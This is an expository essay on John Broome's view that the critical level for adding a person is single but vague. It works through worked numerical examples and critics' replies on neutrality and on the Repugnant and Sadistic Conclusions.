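# Broome's vague critical-level view in population ethics

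## The intuition of neutrality and Broome's case against it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most everyday moral comparisons hold the population fixed, so we weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. When a policy also changes who will exist, we have to ask whether an extra person's existence counts for anything in itself. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the Oxford philosopher John Broome concluded that there is exactly one level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neutral, and that it is vague where this level lies. To reach this conclusion, he had to give up a simpler view that he found, and still finds, very attractive.

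Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, a new person's good and bad effects on others count, such as the joy she brings her parents or the resources she uses up, but the goodness of her own life does not.

Broome's main evidence that people think this way comes from road safety. Suppose a government makes the roads safer and some young people escape an early death. Many of them will later have children, who will have children in turn, and none of these descendants would otherwise have existed. Their total wellbeing will usually be much greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety count the longer lives of the people saved and leave the descendants out. Broome knew of one exception,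 a theoretical paper from 1981. The omission is hard to explain unless economists regard the existence of the extra people as neither good nor bad.

Scarcity cannot explain why we treat creating lives differently from prolonging them. Even if the world already has enough people and each new person leaves less for the rest, existing people also use resources every year they stay alive, and nobody concludes that we should be glad to lose them.

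Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, takes two arguments for the intuition from Narveson's work of the 1960s. The first starts from the premise that one history of the world is better than another only if it is better for someone. Existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, because not existing would then have to be worse for her, and someone who does not exist has no wellbeing. The second argument is that if we owe the duty to promote wellbeing to the people whose wellbeing is at stake, we cannot owe anyone a duty to create her, because if we did not create her, there would be no one we had failed.

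### What the intuition claims

Nobody holds the intuition without limits. If a couple know that any child of theirs would have a short life full of pain, the child's own suffering is a strong reason not to conceive. It is less clear whether there is also an upper limit. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* (Pettersson 2013) distinguishes a version with only a lower limit, on which even a supremely happy life adds nothing, from a version with both limits. Broome allows for either.

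Researchers have begun to test how common the intuition is. Broome called it our most common intuition about population, but Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that lay participants judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, published by The Unjournal, warned that framing effects are difficult to avoid in such surveys. Bruers had only weak confidence in the result and expected answers to change with the populations being compared. Broome points out in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, a 2022 handbook chapter, that many people who are drawn to neutrality also think human extinction would be terrible, although extinction is just a very large reduction in the number of people who will ever live. These points don't affect the logic of the argument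 that follows, but they suggest that some people may find the intuition easier to give up than Broome did.

Broome interprets the intuition of neutrality as a claim about the goodness of states of affairs, namely that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. The claim that nobody ought to create her and nobody ought not to is different, because it is about action. Broome grants that the ordinary intuition may be about action, in which case his argument does not count against it. Neutrality about "subtracting" a person also does not imply neutrality about killing. Broome uses "subtracting" to mean not bringing someone into existence, whereas a person who dies early has still existed and remains part of the world's population over all time.

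A person's lifetime wellbeing is how good her whole life is for her, expressed as a number. The size of the differences between these numbers must be meaningful, so that if four lives stand at 10, 6, 5 and 3, the difference in wellbeing between the first two is twice that between the last two, as Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. A mere addition adds people without changing anyone else's wellbeing. The intuition is then that there is a neutral range of several wellbeing levels, at each of which a mere addition makes the world neither better nor worse.

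### At most one level of equal goodness

Broome's first argument rules out the natural reading of "neither better nor worse" as "equally good". Take a world A with two people, Adam at level 3 and Eve at level 4, and suppose that levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. Adding a third person, Cain, at level 1 gives (3, 4, 1), and adding him at level 3 gives (3, 4, 3). If adding a person within the range is exactly as good as not adding him, both enlarged worlds are exactly as good as A. Since equal goodness is transitive, they are then exactly as good as each other. But (3, 4, 3) is plainly better, because the same three people exist in both worlds, Adam and Eve fare the same in each, and Cain fares better in (3, 4, 3).

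That last step rests on what Broome calls the principle of personal good, which says that if two worlds have the same population, and one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, then that world is better. Few people would deny this. The same contradiction follows from any two different levels, not just 1 and 3, so there can be at most one level at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding her. Adding a person above that level makes the world better, and adding a person below it makes the world worse. The level might still vary with the size of the existing population or with how well off its members are, because the argument shows only that there is at most one level in any given setting.

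In 1996 Broome argued that there must be at least one neutral level, provided that any two worlds are comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are equally good. It is hard to believe that adding a person makes the world worse however good her life is, or better however bad it is, so at some level in between, adding her must make it neither better nor worse. This step also requires that the value of adding her change continuously with how good her life is, without jumping past zero. At the time, though, he thought it more promising to give up the assumption that all worlds are comparable, because a single critical level seemed to him to clash with intuition wherever it was set. If the level is low, existing people should make sacrifices to bring a modestly happy person into being, and if it is high, they should make sacrifices to prevent her existence.

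### Incommensurateness and greedy neutrality

Two things are incommensurate when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Broome's usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who needed him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. The two options served such different values that plausibly neither was better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equally good.

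If mere additions within the neutral range produce incommensurate worlds, the first argument fails, because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive, unlike "equally good". The worlds (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 3) can both be neither better nor worse than A, even though (3, 4, 3) is better than (3, 4, 1). A neutral range is therefore still possible, and it can be as wide as one likes.

Broome's reply is that what survives does not behave like neutrality. His example is a variant of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, a well-known puzzle from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the numbers Rabinowicz gives it, with 1 and 3 again in the neutral range, it looks like this:

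| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is A with Cain added at level 1. This is a mere addition within the range, so B is not worse than A. B and C have the same population. Going from B to C, Eve loses one unit and Cain gains two, so the total rises from 8 to 9, and everyone ends up equal. So C is better than B. It follows that C is not worse than A. If A were better than C, A would also be better than B, because C is better than B. But B is not worse than A.

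Eve is at level 3 in C rather than 4 as in A, which is a loss. C also adds Cain at level 3, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change together ought to be bad, so C ought to be worse than A. But C is not worse than A, so adding Cain, which is neutral by hypothesis, has cancelled the loss to Eve.

C is not better than A either. Suppose a fourth world contains only Adam and Eve, both at 3. A is better than this world because Eve is better off in A. C is this world plus Cain at a level in the neutral range, so C is not better than it and cannot be better than A. A and C cannot be equally good, since A would then be better than B, so they are incommensurate.

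Broome calls neutrality of this kind greedy because it cancels out the goodness or badness of other changes. This applies to gains as well as losses. If Adam is at 3 and Eve at 1, raising Eve to 2 is an improvement and adding Cain at 1 is neutral, but by parallel reasoning the combined result is not better than the starting point. With more newcomers, neutrality can cancel out far greater losses. In another of Rabinowicz's cases, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each while a hundred people come into existence at level 3, and the outcome is still not worse. Rabinowicz notes that the argument for this case is weaker. It relies on a middle world in which the hundred live at level 1 and Adam and Eve keep their high levels, and one may well doubt that a gain of two units for each of a hundred people outweighs such large losses for two.

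Does the trouble come from adding up wellbeing across people? The small example does require that Cain's gain outweigh Eve's loss, though Broome asks only that some trade of this sort be an improvement, and someone who cares about equality has reason to agree. Cullity, in *Weighing Lives*, a review that shares its title with the book, shows that the difficulty goes deeper. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, and take three worlds with two inhabitants each, drawn from three possible people:

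| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | does not exist |
| G | 1 | does not exist | 10 |
| H | does not exist | 10 | 1 |

Only the first person lives in both F and G, and she is better off in F. The two worlds otherwise differ only in which people within the neutral range exist. If neutral changes can never offset a gain or loss, F is better than G. By the same reasoning, G is better than H and H is better than F, which violates the transitivity of "better than". This contradiction doesn't depend on trading one person's gain against another's loss. It follows from the rule that a bad change plus neutral changes is always bad, whenever the neutral range contains more than one level. Anyone who keeps such a range must therefore accept some greediness.

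Broome encountered an early form of the problem in 1996. Suppose two people live at level 1, and two more are added, one with a good life at 3 and one with a bad life at −1. A neutral addition and a bad one should be bad together, but if the neutral range runs from zero upwards without limit, the enlarged world is merely incommensurate with the original. Broome hesitated then to blame the theory. The economist David Donaldson had suggested to him that the fault might lie in the intuition, and a variation supports this. If both newcomers live at 1 instead, the total is the same, so on a simple utilitarian comparison the two enlarged worlds are equally good. Yet the intuition implies that adding the first pair is bad but adding the second is not.

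By the time of *Weighing Lives*, Broome had rejected the neutral range, for reasons as much practical as logical. We wanted neutrality so that we could ignore population when judging policies, but we cannot do so if neutrality is greedy. Broome's main example is climate change, which will kill very many people. The 2022 chapter cites an estimate of about 7 million deaths a year by 2100 if the world does little to prevent it, and about 1.5 million with moderately strenuous efforts. Climate change will also alter how many people ever live, through migration and the loss of the victims' descendants. This change is likely to be large, since nothing in human demography seems to return population to its earlier path. If there is a neutral range, a large difference in population creates so much incommensurateness that even these deaths may not make the overall outcome worse. We would then have to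 say that climate change is probably neither good nor bad, and much the same about a tax reform. Broome rejects the neutral range because he finds this absurd.

Broome's alternative, that there is at most one neutral level of wellbeing, is hardly easier to accept. It implies that adding a person nearly always makes the world better or worse, so we have to value population effects that we used to ignore. Broome considers shrinking these effects by discounting future wellbeing, but he rejects this because a discount rate high enough to help would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars count as far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War.

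Broome leaves one way for part of the intuition to survive. A couple may do nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child, even if her life would make the world better. Similarly, we might be entitled to disregard a change in population when deciding what to do, even if the change would be very good or very bad. Broome raises this possibility without arguing for it. Accepting it would require him to drop a premise he relied on in 1996, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make the world less good than it could have been. He had used that premise to infer that adding a person has no value in itself, on the grounds that a couple does nothing wrong by remaining childless.

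## Broome's view: one critical level, vaguely located

If there is only one level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding her, a theory of population must count every other addition as a gain or a loss. Broome calls this level the neutral level for existence. Economists call it the critical level; let v stand for it. On Broome's theory, each person contributes the amount by which her wellbeing exceeds v, and this amount is negative if she falls short. For a world of n people whose wellbeing adds up to T, the value is

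Σ(wᵢ − v) = T − nv

where wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i. Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, gives a small example with v at 2. Three people at levels 1, 2 and 3 contribute −1, 0 and 1, so their world has a value of 0. Without the first person the value is 1. The smaller world is better, even though its total wellbeing is 5 rather than 6.

Broome calls this the standardized total principle. In the chapter of *Weighing Lives* (2004) with that name, he presents it as the only sensible way to understand total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most wellbeing. One can see why from how we measure wellbeing. Only the differences between levels are meaningful, so we can put the zero wherever we like, as with temperature. On the scale used so far, the world (3, 4) has a total of 7 and (3, 3, 3) has a total of 9. If we lower every number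 by 3, the same worlds become (0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the smaller one now has the larger total, even though nobody's life has changed. So totals can't rank populations of different sizes until we have settled how good a life must be for its addition to count as a gain. Once we have set that level, v, shifting the whole scale shifts v too, and each difference between a person's wellbeing and v stays the same.

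The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that we should rank populations of the same size by their total wellbeing. Broome argued for this for a single group of people in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and in *Weighing Lives* he extends it to different groups of equal size. The second is that v is the same whoever else exists. Take a world X with m people and a larger world Y with n people. Add n − m people to X, all at level v. None of these additions makes the world better or worse, so the padded world is exactly as good as X. It is also the same size as Y, so we can compare totals. X is better than Y if

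T(X) + (n − m)v > T(Y), which is the same as T(X) − mv > T(Y) − nv.

The second assumption is more controversial. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga point out in *The structure of critical sets* that critical levels may depend on how well off everyone else is. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing, has a critical level of this kind. In the world (3, 4) the critical level is 3.5, because adding anyone above the average raises the average. Broome excludes such theories by assuming the separability of persons, which means that the contribution of some people's wellbeing doesn't depend on how others fare or whether they exist. Separability has some appeal. If we count everyone who ever lives, average utilitarianism makes the value of having a child today depend on how well off Bronze Age farmers were. But Vallentyne thinks that what matters is whether an action wrongs anyone,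 and that his objections to Broome's theory cast doubt on separability.

### Why Broome puts the level above zero

The formula leaves open where v lies. Broome puts it above the zero level. He defines a person's wellbeing at a time as zero if living on at that level is exactly as good for her as dying. A whole life at this level has zero lifetime wellbeing. Broome doesn't think we can compare a life with never existing, as we would have to under the more familiar definition, where a life at zero is exactly as good for a person as never existing. His own definition therefore doesn't settle whether adding a life at zero is neutral or bad.

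Broome thinks that the critical level, v, is above zero. If living on is no better than dying, life at that moment must be very poor, perhaps as bad as being in a coma. A life spent entirely at the zero level would then be like a life spent entirely in a coma, and it seems better that such a life never start. If so, a life at the zero level is below v.

Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, asks what is supposed to be bad about such a life. It can't be bad for the person, because then she would be better off dying, and her wellbeing would be below zero. Broome suggests elsewhere in the book that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But in his framework the goodness of a world depends only on how wellbeing is distributed across people and over their lives. The meaninglessness of a life doesn't depend on how other people fare, so it would have to lie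 in the pattern of wellbeing within that life, which here is zero throughout. Yet someone pursuing a worthwhile project could have the same pattern, if the strain of the struggle exactly balanced the pleasure of looking forward to success, and tiredness exactly balanced the pleasure of achieving it.

Broome could drop the appeal to meaninglessness and judge that a life at zero is better not started. He would then not have to explain the badness. But the formula gives the same value to any two lives with the same lifetime wellbeing, so he would have to say that the busy life is also better not started, which is much less obvious than it is for the coma.

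Broome's second reason is that we value longevity. Suppose life can go on for four periods, each at level 1. If one person lives for all four, the value is 4 − v. If one person lives for the first two and another for the last two, it is 4 − 2v. The total wellbeing is the same, but the single long life is better if v is above zero and equally good if v is zero. Broome's example is a couple who can either extend the life of their child or have a new baby. Most people think it obvious that the couple should save the child, even if the wellbeing at each time would be the same either way.

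Bykvist doubts that this judgement has much to do with longevity. If the couple let their child die, she is worse off than she would have been, whereas nobody is worse off if they don't have a baby. Parents also have special duties to the children they already have. Neither consideration enters the formula, which would favour one long life over two short ones even if the lives belonged to three different people, none of whom existed yet. The formula also gives the expected answer in the couple's case only if v is very high. Suppose that dying now would cost the child 40 units of wellbeing and that the baby would have an excellent life at 80. It is then better to have the baby unless v is at least 40. Many people would still save the child if the baby's life were blissful, and to match their judgement v would have to be close to the level of a blissful life.

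The couple's case therefore gives little support to a positive v. But someone who still prefers one long life to two short ones when none of these people exists yet has a reason to set v above zero, and Bykvist does not argue against that preference. Bykvist would set v at zero, but adds that it could be vague there too, since it is plausibly vague which lives are neutral for the people who live them.

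### How the level can be vague

Neither argument settles how far above zero v lies. The clash with intuition that put Broome off a critical level in 1996 is milder if the level has no precise location. In a 2000 article on cost-benefit analysis, Broome suggested that the single level might be very vague.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome explains vagueness by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is redder than the orange and bluish purple is not, but some colours in between are borderline. We could draw a sharp boundary at any of these borderline colours, and each way of drawing it is a sharpening of "redder than the orange". A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

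In the same way, each admissible value of v gives a sharpening of "better than" for worlds, and together these values make up the range of vagueness. Every sharpening has exactly one critical level, so it is determinately true that there is exactly one, but no particular level is determinately the critical level. Ordinary vague words work the same way on this account. Every sharpening of "tall" has a cut-off, but no particular height is determinately the cut-off.

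Take the worlds A = (3, 4) and C = (3, 3, 3) from the mere addition example, and suppose that the range of vagueness runs from 1 to 3.

| Critical level | Value of A (7 − 2v) | Value of C (9 − 3v) | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | equally good |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A |

C is better if v is below 2, and A is better if v is above 2. Since the range includes values on both sides of 2, it is indeterminate which world is better.

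The vagueness of v doesn't affect comparisons between populations of the same size. The world B = (3, 4, 1) has a value of 8 − 3v, so C is better than B by one unit whatever v is. More generally, the difference in value between two worlds is the difference in their totals minus v times the difference in their numbers of people, so v cancels out when the numbers are equal. When the numbers differ, the ranking switches at the value of v equal to the difference in totals divided by the difference in numbers, which is 2/1 = 2 for A and C. The ranking is indeterminate only if this value falls within the range of vagueness.

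### What remains of neutrality

Suppose we add Cain at level 2 without affecting anyone else. This makes the world better if v is below 2 and worse if v is above 2. Adding him is therefore neither determinately better nor determinately worse than leaving him out, and the same holds for every level strictly inside the range. If the range is wide, it includes most of the lives people feel neutral about. Adding a person above the range is determinately better, and adding one below it is determinately worse.

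The intuition of neutrality is stronger: it holds that adding Cain is neither better nor worse. On Broome's view this is true only if v is exactly 2, in which case the two worlds are equally good. On every other sharpening, adding him is either better or worse. So it is never determinately true that an addition within the range is neither better nor worse. The claim that there are several neutral levels is false on every sharpening. Broome accepts that we cannot say that adding such a person is good or that it is bad, but he denies that we can therefore say it is neither.

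### Vagueness is greedy too

A neutral range was greedy because supposedly neutral additions cancelled real gains and losses. Broome recognises that additions within the range of vagueness have much the same effect. In Rabinowicz's case, Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people come into existence at 3. If v is 1, the original world is worth 68 and the new one 204, since each of its 102 people is 2 units above v. If v is 3, the original world is worth 64 and the new one 0. It is therefore indeterminate whether the change makes the world worse. Broome can't object that the verdict when v is 1 lets many small gains outweigh two large losses, because he accepts such trade-offs when he ranks populations of the same size by their totals.

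If existing people lose L units in total and n people come into existence at level u, the new world is better when v is below the switching point, u − L/n. As n grows, this point moves closer to u. So if u is above the bottom of the range but still within it, enough newcomers will make any loss indeterminate, however large. Adam and Eve lose 64 units, and with the range starting at 1, more than 32 newcomers are enough. Narrowing the range doesn't remove the problem. If it started at 2.9, more than 640 newcomers would still make the loss indeterminate.

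Gains can disappear in the same way. Cullity compares (10, 10, 5, 5) with a world in which the third person is at 1 and the fourth doesn't exist, where the critical level v is vague between 0 and 10. The first world has a higher total and a higher average, and the third person is better off in it. But if v is 10, the first world is worth −10 and the second −9, so it is not determinately true that the first is better.

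Broome replies that he never offered vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality. Greediness counts against a theory that calls these additions neutral, because a neutral addition should not cancel anything. On Broome's theory, the additions usually have a value, which can be large. If v is 1, the hundred newcomers contribute 200 units, so it is no surprise that they outweigh a loss of 64. If v is 3, they contribute nothing and the loss remains. A neutral addition does not cancel a loss on any sharpening.

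This answers the complaint about what "neutral" means, but the practical results remain. The 2000 article concedes that they are incredible for cost-benefit analysis, and Bykvist notes that in *Weighing Lives* Broome makes a similar admission about a wide range of vagueness. Climate change is again the main case. In 2005 Broome expected that it would almost certainly change the population by more than the number of people it killed.

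As an invented example, suppose climate change kills 100 million people, who lose 30 units each, and also leads to 10 billion extra people over the coming centuries, all at level 3. The loss comes to 0.3 units for each extra person, so climate change makes the world better if the critical level v is below 2.7 and worse if v is above it. If there are 10 billion fewer people instead, climate change makes the world worse if v is below 3.3 and better if v is above it. If the range for v runs from 1 to 5, it is indeterminate in both cases whether climate change is bad. If future people would live at level 8, well above the range, climate change is determinately good if it leads to more people and determinately bad if it leads to fewer, and the deaths hardly affect the result.

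Broome accepts in the 2022 chapter that we have no right to assume climate change is bad just because it will kill millions, since we do not know the value of population. Vagueness adds a further difficulty, because if the value of v is indeterminate, no research into demography or ethics would discover it.

Broome rejected the neutral range because it implies that climate change is probably neither good nor bad. With a vague critical level, it may be indeterminate whether climate change is good or bad, and Rabinowicz asks whether this is any more credible. The two results are different, but neither lets us say with confidence that climate change is bad. Rabinowicz doubts that Broome takes it to be obviously bad on the whole, so he finds it unclear what is supposed to be incredible about the neutral-range result. Broome grants in *Weighing Lives* that it is just as hard to know how to choose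 on either view. The climate case therefore gives him little reason to prefer a vague critical level to a neutral range, and his preference has to rest on other arguments.

A narrower range of vagueness would make fewer comparisons indeterminate, but Broome also wants the range wide enough to soften the Repugnant Conclusion and the opposite problem that comes with a high critical level. Cullity reports that Broome settles for the least implausible compromise between the two and accepts that any compromise will be somewhat counterintuitive.

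## Where the critical level should lie: the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions

Broome's is not the only theory with a single critical level. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, defend a level that is sharp and lies above zero. On their theory, critical-level generalized utilitarianism, the value of a world is

Σ[g(wᵢ) − g(v)]

where g is an increasing function of wellbeing. If g(w) = w, this is Broome's formula. If g is strictly concave, so that its graph flattens as wellbeing rises, one more unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, and the theory gives priority to the worse off.

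Blackorby and Donaldson first proposed a critical-level theory in 1984. According to Bossert and colleagues, Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify, and Blackorby and Donaldson then developed a version with a range of levels.

### The case for a fixed positive level

The economists' argument that the critical level is the same in every population starts from an example that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) adapt from Parfit in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. A parent has a disabled child who will live at wellbeing level 0 without extra resources. The parent can spend the resources on this child, who will then live at 5, or have a second child, who will live at 6 while the first stays at 0. The parent is at 6 either way, so the choice is between (6, 5) and (6, 0, 6).

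We can also count Euclid, who is long dead and whom the choice can't affect. If Euclid lived at level 4, average wellbeing is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so average utilitarianism favours helping the disabled child. If Euclid lived at −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so it favours having the second child. As with the Bronze Age farmers, it seems absurd for the choice to depend on Euclid's wellbeing. Blackorby and colleagues rule this out with existence independence, an axiom close to Broome's separability of persons. Under this axiom, a comparison of two worlds should not depend on whether people who are equally well off in both exist at all.

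The axiom implies a fixed critical level. Suppose adding someone at level c to a particular world leaves it exactly as good. Everyone else is equally well off with or without her, so the axiom lets us swap them for any other group without changing the comparison. Therefore c is the critical level for every population.

The parent's choice also gives some reason to put the critical level, v, above zero. Helping the disabled child gives a total of 11 for two people, and having a second child gives a total of 12 for three, so helping is better only if v is above 1. If v is zero, having the second child is better, which many people find hard to accept.

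The economists' main reason for a positive level, though, is to avoid what Parfit made famous as the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely above zero. If v is zero, ten people at level 100 have a value of 1,000, and more than 10,000 people at level 0.1 have a higher value. If v is 2, each person at level 0.1 subtracts 1.9, so no number of them can be better than the ten.

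The 2005 paper derives the Repugnant Conclusion from assumptions weaker than adding up wellbeing. The derivation starts with ten people at 100 and adds 990 people at 1, which makes the world better if adding anyone above zero is an improvement. Sharing the same total equally then leaves everyone at 1.99, which is at least as good unless one positively prefers inequality. Raising everyone to 2 is a further improvement. A thousand people at 2 are therefore better than ten people at 100, and the same steps work for any other levels above zero. Blackorby and colleagues reject the first step because they think it treats people who never exist as having interests.

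A positive critical level is not a reason to end lives that fall below it, since an early death doesn't remove anyone from the population. Suppose v is 2 and two people live at levels 4 and 1, so the value of the world is 2 − 1 = 1. If the second person died early, reducing her lifetime wellbeing to 0, the value would fall to 2 − 2 = 0, so it is better that she live on. If she had never existed, however, the value would have been 2.

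### The Sadistic Conclusion

Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, showed in the thesis *Future Generations* (2000) that a positive level has an equally unwelcome consequence. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, that any population of terrible lives is better than some larger population of lives above zero. Even small populations can produce this result. In an example from the 2001 paper, v is 30, so one person at −30 has a value of −60 and four people at 10 have a value of −80. One life worse than nothing is then better than four lives that are good for the people living them. This happens with any positive v, because lives between zero and v subtract value, and enough of them will subtract more than any given amount of suffering does.

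Blackorby and colleagues accept this consequence for two reasons. Their theory already implies that each addition of a life between zero and v is undesirable, so they don't find it surprising that many such additions can be worse than a few terrible lives. They also point out that any world with average wellbeing above v is better than any world with an average below it. So if any available option has an average above v, the best option does too, and we don't have to choose between terrible lives and mediocre ones.

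Their first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks the Sadistic Conclusion shows that adding mediocre lives is not bad. Their second reason is about choosing the best outcome when we know what each option will bring. If we are uncertain, a policy may risk producing a world below v, so it matters how bad that world would be.

The 2001 paper describes a restricted theory that avoids both conclusions. It uses the critical level v only for worlds whose average is above v. It ranks worlds by their average when the average lies between zero and v, and by their total when the average is zero or below. It also places every world with a positive average above every world with a negative one, which rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. But under this theory, the right choice can depend on how well off Euclid was. With v at 2, the parent should help the disabled child if Euclid lived at 10, and have the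 second child if he lived at −14. The paper proves that, given its basic axioms and critical levels that are never negative, any theory that avoids both conclusions must sometimes let its rankings depend on how well off unaffected people are. The economists would rather accept the Sadistic Conclusion, and Broome can't use the restricted theory either, because it violates separability.

Bykvist argues that Broome faces a dilemma. If v is zero, his theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and if v is positive, it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Raising v makes the first more tolerable and the second less so. If v is the level of a fairly good life, it isn't very troubling that a huge population slightly above v is better than a small population of excellent lives. But then adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding a great many good lives that fall below v. If v is close to zero,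 the lives below v that can be worse to add than miserable ones are themselves very poor, but enough lives only slightly better than these can outweigh a small population of excellent lives.

### Does vagueness help?

Broome answers that the critical level is vague, and that both conclusions become less troubling if it is vague over a wide range. To test this, suppose the critical level v ranges from 0 to 4, and compare ten terrible lives at −10 with a hundred modest lives at 2.

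| Critical level | Ten lives at −10 | A hundred lives at 2 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 200 | the modest lives |
| 2 | −120 | 0 | the modest lives |
| 4 | −140 | −200 | the terrible lives |

The sharpenings rank the two populations differently, so it is indeterminate which is better. The n lives at 2 have a value of n(2 − v), and the ten terrible lives have a value of −100 − 10v. If v is 4, the terrible lives are better once n exceeds 70. If v is 0, the modest lives are better however many there are. So when n exceeds 70, the terrible lives are neither determinately better nor determinately worse. Someone who is sure that a few terrible lives are worse than many modest ones will think this concedes too much.

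Vagueness has a similar effect on the Repugnant Conclusion. With the same range, it is indeterminate whether ten people at 100 are better or worse than 2,000 people at 1. The 2,000 are better if v is 0, and the ten are better if v is 1 or more. But a large enough population at a level above the range is determinately better than the ten. At level 5, more than 960 people are enough. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5 is, so Broome has a reason to set the top of the range high.

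Broome also has a reason to extend the bottom of the range down to zero, but his own arguments for a positive v count against this. He thinks it very plausible that a life spent entirely at the zero level would be better not started. If this is determinately true, v is above zero on every sharpening. Suppose v ranges only from 1 to 4, and compare ten lives at −10 with n lives at 0.5. If v is 1, the ten lives have a value of −110 and the n lives a value of −0.5n, so the ten are better once n exceeds 220. If v is higher, the threshold is lower. The ten terrible lives are therefore determinately better than any population of more than 220 lives at 0.5, slightly above zero.

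Giving priority to the worse off only raises the number of lives needed. If g counts each unit below zero twice, the ten terrible lives at −10 have a value of −210 when v is 1, and a group of lives at 0.5 must number more than 420 to be determinately worse.

Broome could reply that a life at 0.5 is barely better than a life in a coma, so it is less shocking to rank a few hundred such lives below ten terrible ones than it would be to rank good lives there. The reply is fair if the bottom of the range is close to zero, but it weakens as the bottom rises. Broome's view still implies that it is better for ten people in torment to exist than for a few hundred people who are not suffering on balance.

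Alternatively, Broome could let the range include zero. It would then be indeterminate whether a life at zero is bad to add or merely neutral, and he could no longer conclude that v is positive. This would not avoid the dilemma either. On the sharpening that puts v at zero, the Repugnant Conclusion is true. On every sharpening that puts v above zero, however slightly, some positive lives fall below v, so the Sadistic Conclusion is true. If lives at 0.5 count as barely above zero, both conclusions are true when v is 0.3, because enough lives at 0.5 are better than any population of excellent lives and enough lives at 0.2 are worse than any population of terrible ones. So it is determinately true that at least one of the conclusions holds, even though it is indeterminate which.

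Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes a related problem. Suppose one life is slightly above v, and another is the same except for one fewer sweet and one more hangnail, which puts it below v. Enough lives of the better kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough of the worse kind are worse than any population of awful lives. A tiny difference between lives thus makes an enormous difference to the value of populations. Thornley calls this Maximal Repugnance and shows that every theory with a single critical level implies it. Thornley classifies Broome's theory as one with a range of critical levels, and such theories can avoid the problem if the levels in the range are incommensurate. But each sharpening of Broome's theory has exactly one critical level. It is therefore determinately true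 that such a pair of lives exists, although it is indeterminate which pair it is.

### Putting the level at zero

Bykvist's proposal to set v at zero means accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which he regards as the lesser evil. With v at zero, adding a person makes the world better if her life is good for her and worse if it is bad for her. Rabinowicz is drawn to a similar view, although he defends a neutral range. If the bottom of the range were above zero, some lives would be good for the people living them but bad for the world, which he finds rather implausible.

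The vagueness that Bykvist allows in v differs from Broome's. Suppose the boundary between lives that are good for a person and lives that are bad for her could lie anywhere from −1 to 1 on some scale. On Bykvist's proposal, each sharpening puts v at the same point as this boundary. It may then be indeterminate both whether a life at 0.5 is good for the person and whether adding it improves the world, but there is no sharpening on which a life is good for her and adding it is bad for the world. The Sadistic Conclusion is therefore determinately false, and the Repugnant Conclusion is determinately true.

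Broome is badly placed to object to the second of these results, because he thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is no strong reason to reject a theory. He argues that we have reason to find it repugnant only if we accept the intuition of neutrality, which he has given up. He also distrusts any intuition about very large numbers. In *Weighing Lives* he compares moral theory to engineering. People could judge by eye whether a log bridge would hold, but they had to rely on calculation once they began to span wide rivers with steel. The cables that hold up a suspension bridge, for example, look far too thin. Similarly, our moral intuitions come from dealing with a few people at a time, and Broome thinks they can't tell us much about tens of billions. Moral theory has no test like a bridge's collapse, though, so only more theory can reveal its mistakes.

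Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, replies to Broome and others that the case for distrusting our intuitions about large numbers is unconvincing. Even if Broome is right, his argument covers only some cases. We can easily picture one person at −30 and four people at 10, so our reaction to the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't always depend on large numbers. Distrusting these intuitions therefore helps Bykvist, who has to accept only the Repugnant Conclusion, more than it helps Broome, who needs a defence against both conclusions.

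Both conclusions also depend on what it means for a whole life to be worth living. Cullity points out that "a life barely worth living" can mean a life only just worth continuing, which is slightly above zero, or a life only just worth starting, which is slightly above v. Broome accepts the Repugnant Conclusion for lives only just worth starting, which may be very satisfactory if v is high. He allows that one could call a life worth living if it is better for the person than a life spent entirely at zero, but he doesn't find the notion especially useful. Bykvist finds this surprising in someone so close to utilitarianism, since whether we should create a person seems to depend on whether her life would be good for her.

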